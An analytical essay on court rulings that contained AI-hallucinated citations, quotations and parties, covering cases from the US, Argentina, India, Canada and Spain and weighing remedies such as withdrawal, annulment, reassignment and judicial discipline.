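Courts usually withdraw or overturn a ruling once someone shows that it contains AI errors, but the judge seldom faces discipline. The best-known examples are two American federal rulings from the summer of 2025. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals was hearing a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix, who said its directors had misled them about a treatment awaiting official approval (Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*). His June opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to them, according to The Washington Times (2025).

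In July, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that limits teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. His order misquoted the law, named plaintiffs and defendants who had nothing to do with the case, and referred to sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the case. *Ethical Issues with Judicial Use of Generative AI* (Hoeflich, 2026) quotes a speech in which Senator Charles Grassley described these errors.

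Lawyers pointed out the mistakes, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards*, and both judges replaced their rulings. Wingate at first blamed "clerical errors". Neither judge publicly confirmed that AI was involved until Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them that October. Both blamed their staff in letters dated 20 and 21 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers and the intern's university. Wingate said that a clerk had used AI and that his chambers had no rules about it.

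Both judges also said the rulings were drafts that went onto the public docket before the usual checks. Skipping those checks would explain the false quotations better than it would explain the wrong parties. A citation check is meant to catch a bad quotation, but a judge who had read Wingate's order with the case in mind should have noticed that the plaintiffs were unfamiliar. Wingate now requires a second reviewer and a printed copy of every cited case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The printouts would help a reviewer catch an invented precedent, but they would not help with an invented witness.

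A year later, in October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated Judge Wingate's injunction against the Mississippi law and assigned the case to a different judge.

### Orders that lawyers wrote

In some of the best-known cases, the judge may never have used a language model. State judges commonly rely on lawyers to prepare their orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) noted about a Georgia divorce. Nimat Shahid wanted to reopen the divorce because her husband had served her by publication, a way of notifying someone who cannot be found. She had moved to Texas and said he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. Judge Yolanda Parker-Smith refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases.

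The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had prepared that order, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). The Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) says only that the order "purports" to be Lynch's work and makes no finding about "who (or what)" inserted the cases. But Lynch had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, so they almost certainly came from her side. Shahid pointed them out on appeal. Lynch's brief did not address the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant, including one supporting a request that Shahid pay attorney's fees.

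The appeals court vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could. It did not decide whether Shahid should have won, because it could not meaningfully review an order based on cases that didn't exist.

The same thing happened in a murder case. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years, asked for a new trial, and a Georgia judge refused in an order that a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had written most of. The state's Supreme Court questioned Leslie about the order at oral argument and then demanded an explanation for nine bad citations. She admitted using AI without checking the results. *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026) suspended her from practising before the court for six months and told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared. The prosecutors also had to give Payne's lawyers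 anything they had written to the trial court about the draft, including any apology. Payne still had no decision on her appeal, because the court had spent its time on the citations.

Parties can also lose the right to complain. In the California Court of Appeal's *Joan Pablo Torres Campos v. Leslie Ann Munoz* (2026), former partners disagreed over who should have a dog named Kyra. Munoz cited a fictional 1984 case, *Marriage of Twigg*, which she had found in a Reddit article by a blogger and animal rescuer. A court commissioner ruled for her and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order, and the lawyer included *Twigg* in it. Torres objected only on appeal, about a year later. The appeals court agreed that relying on fictional cases is an abuse of discretion, but it upheld the order because his side had drafted it and had not objected earlier.

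Munoz's lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, assured the appeals court that *Twigg* was real and gave a date and two more references for it, all false. She later explained that she had assumed somebody had checked the case because it was in the trial court's official record, so a judge's signature had made an invented case more believable. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the court fined her $5,000 and that the commissioner has since become a judge.

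A party who objects promptly does better, at least on appeal. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, a California mother wanted a protective order to keep her son's father away from the boy. Volokh (2026) reports in *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* that one side's lawyer cited a fictitious case and the other side "directly and swiftly" told the trial court. The judge relied on the case anyway and refused the order. The appeals court reversed that decision in May 2026.

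### An Argentine conviction, annulled and restored

A robbery conviction in the Argentine province of Chubut was in danger even though nobody had found invented law in the judgment. In June 2025 a judge in the town of Esquel sentenced the defendant to two and a half years in prison. The defence appealed over the evidence and did not mention AI, but the appeal judges noticed a stray line in the judgment, which in English reads "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". In point IV the judge had refused to exclude the two main pieces of prosecution evidence, security camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car.

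In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial. Judge Carina Estefanía wrote that the trial judge had not disclosed his use of AI or his prompt, so nobody could trace his reasoning, and that he had probably delegated the decision. He had also apparently given the chatbot the names of people in the case, against the province's rules. She admitted the court would never have discovered any of this without the stray line in his ruling.

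The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in March 2026, which many accounts of the case omit. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, it held that a court may annul a judgment only for concrete harm to a party or a substantial violation of constitutional guarantees. Breaking the province's AI rules is a failure of duty but does not by itself invalidate a ruling. The court wrote that a judge must give reasons that others can check, but that his deliberation is secret and he does not have to list the tools he used. It sent the case to a new appeal panel to decide the defence's original complaints.

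The highest court was right that the line does not prove delegation. The word "re-edited" suggests that the chatbot was reworking a text that the judge may have written himself. But a defendant can hardly prove that a chatbot harmed him if the prompts are part of secret deliberations. The new panel partly makes up for this, since other judges will consider his objections to the evidence. The court also opened an ethics investigation of the trial judge, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*.

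### Invented precedents in India

India's Supreme Court has been much stricter when the precedents themselves were false. A bank had asked a tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. The tribunal agreed in August 2024, citing six precedents. Three did not exist, and the tribunal attributed invented paragraphs to the other three, which were real. The bank swore that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that they came from the tribunal's own research. An appeal tribunal repeated all six in its judgment without noticing the problems. A lawyer for one of the company's suspended directors exposed them in the Supreme Court.

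In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India set aside both rulings. It said that a decision resting on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the inventions affected the result. The court sent the case back to the Mumbai tribunal, asked it to decide within about two weeks, and expressed no view on who should win. It added that it did not object to the proper use of AI.

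In February, the same two judges had taken up a similar case at the Supreme Court of India, *Gummadi Usha Rani versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). A trial court had cited four fake judgments in a property dispute. The High Court recognised that AI had invented them but upheld the decision because it thought the result was right. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the disputed evidence, a report on the property's physical features.

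### Cases without a final answer

The newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that the defendants in a Quebec commercial fraud case were appealing a judgment of more than $120 million, which they said cited invented decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. When National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* discussed the case, nobody had confirmed that the judge used AI.

A Quebec court has annulled a decision over the use of AI, though it was made by an arbitrator rather than a judge. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, relied on invented authorities in a dispute between a clinic and a health authority, and the court gave the parties 60 days to choose a replacement (Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026)). False and untraceable sources made up most of the award's legal basis. The court found that he had "delegated his authority" (Blakes' *When AI Hallucinates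 the Law*), and it inferred this from the award itself, without needing to see his prompts.

In Spain, a magistrate uploaded the papers in a case to ChatGPT, used it to draft the judgment and forgot to delete the questions. The official in charge of judicial discipline has proposed a fifteen-day suspension and a fine of €501, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026). Prosecutors think there was no disciplinary offence and want the proceedings dropped. The disciplinary commission had not decided by mid-May 2026. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma judge has admitted issuing fictitious AI-generated citations.

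### Which remedy fits?

The quickest remedy is for the judge to correct the ruling, as Neals and Wingate did. This is little trouble for the parties, but it is enough only if the judge had reached his own decision and the errors were in the write-up. If invented declarations helped to persuade him, he needs to reconsider the decision as well as the text. Grassley also worried that replacing the rulings could hide the mistakes. The judges answered that flawed opinions should not stay on the public docket, and that the clerks' offices had kept the originals. It would be better to leave the original on the docket, clearly marked as withdrawn. The parties could then see what had changed, and other lawyers would be less likely to trust its citations the way Bonar trusted *Twigg*.

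If the judge does not correct the ruling, the losing party has to appeal, and appeals courts disagree about how serious an error must be to overturn a ruling. Suppose the judge in the roofing case rules for the roofer and cites four precedents, one of them invented. In India, the ruling would be overturned. In California, the homeowner must show that the judge relied on the invented case "in material part" and that she has not given up the right to complain. If all four precedents are real but the judge has left a chatbot's message in the text, neither the Indian nor the California rule helps her. The Esquel judges might have annulled the ruling, but the highest court in Chubut would require proof of harm.

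The Indian rule is simple and gives courts a strong reason to check, but it harms innocent parties. The bank lost an order it had held for nearly two years, though it had no part in the research that spoiled the order. It might have kept the order under a test of material reliance, since the appeal tribunal had also relied on a clause in the guarantee. California's test seems fairer when removing the invented reasons still leaves a real one that is enough to support the result. The test is harder to apply when a judge gives several reasons together and nobody can tell which one persuaded her.

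A party who wins an appeal usually gets a new decision, often from the same court. A judge who has already ruled one way may look for real cases that support the same conclusion. The California court accepted that the commissioner could have reached the same result about Kyra using genuine law. Assigning a new judge, as the Fifth Circuit did, gives the parties someone who hasn't already decided the case, but she has to learn it from the beginning. Reassignment is probably justified when there are signs that the first judge didn't decide the case himself, and excessive when he carelessly signed a lawyer's draft.

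### Error or misconduct?

Disciplinary bodies normally leave legal mistakes to the appeals courts. Under the federal Judicial Conduct and Disability Act, a chief judge may dismiss a complaint that is "directly related to the merits of a decision or procedural ruling". This is meant to protect judges' independence. If judges could be punished for getting the law wrong, they would have an incentive to rule the way their disciplinary body preferred. Judges also disagree about the law in good faith, and a reversal on appeal does not mean that the trial judge behaved badly.

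That reasoning does not protect invented law very well. No school of legal interpretation would lead a judge to a case that does not exist, and punishing her for citing one would not pressure her to favour either side. The complaint is about how carefully she did her job. But a lawyer's draft can deceive an honest judge, and a wrong page number can make a real case look fake. So it makes sense always to treat an invented citation as an error, but to treat it as misconduct only if the judge knew about it, ignored a warning or made no serious attempt to check. The trial judge in *Contreras* had a warning, unlike the commissioner in the dog case.

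The Supreme Court of India went further in February, saying that a decision based on fake judgments is misconduct, "not an error in the decision making". By July it was using milder wording for judges, describing an advocate's citation of unverified AI precedents as "misconduct" but a judge's reliance on them as "a serious lapse" (Supreme Court of India). It told the Bar Council to propose disciplinary measures for advocates and ordered nothing comparable for judges.

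American courts show a similar difference. Lynch, Bonar and Leslie all received penalties, but the judges who signed the orders received none in the same rulings. This is partly procedural, since appeals courts do not usually discipline judges, and the Georgia Supreme Court noted that its decision did not affect any proceedings by the state's Judicial Qualifications Commission. Hoeflich thinks that sanctions for judges are not coming "anytime soon" and that courts are relying on embarrassment and advice instead. He also points out that a hallucination in a ruling can do more harm than one in a lawyer's brief, because it may affect other cases before anyone finds it.

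A judge is easier to discipline for a private consultation than for a wrong citation. West Virginia's highest court admonished Judge Kaufman for a telephone call without asking whether he had decided the case correctly. If a court holds that a model's answer is a forbidden communication, a litigant could complain about the exchange itself, and the rule against reviewing the merits would be much less of an obstacle.

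New York may settle part of the question by statute. In November 2026 State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill that would make it misconduct for a judge's order to contain "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or case law that do not exist. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction, according to the Queens Daily Eagle. The bill would not ban judges from using AI. Hinchey says it would be the first such law in the country and plans to push for it in the 2027 session.

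The culpability question is the most useful part of this test because it lets the commission treat a judge who trusted a lawyer's draft differently from one who pasted in a chatbot's answer. The outcome question matters more for the parties than for discipline, because a judge who checks nothing is equally careless whether or not the invented case changed the result.

Hinchey's bill also covers only the kind of failure that is easiest to find. It would not apply to a New York judge who let a model decide a case and then checked every citation. Even the failures it covers can go unnoticed, as the six precedents in Mumbai did on appeal. In the other known cases, somebody noticed wrong names or a leftover piece of a chatbot conversation. None was discovered because a summary had omitted an argument or a model had supplied the conclusion, so we can learn very little from the known cases about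 how often that happens.
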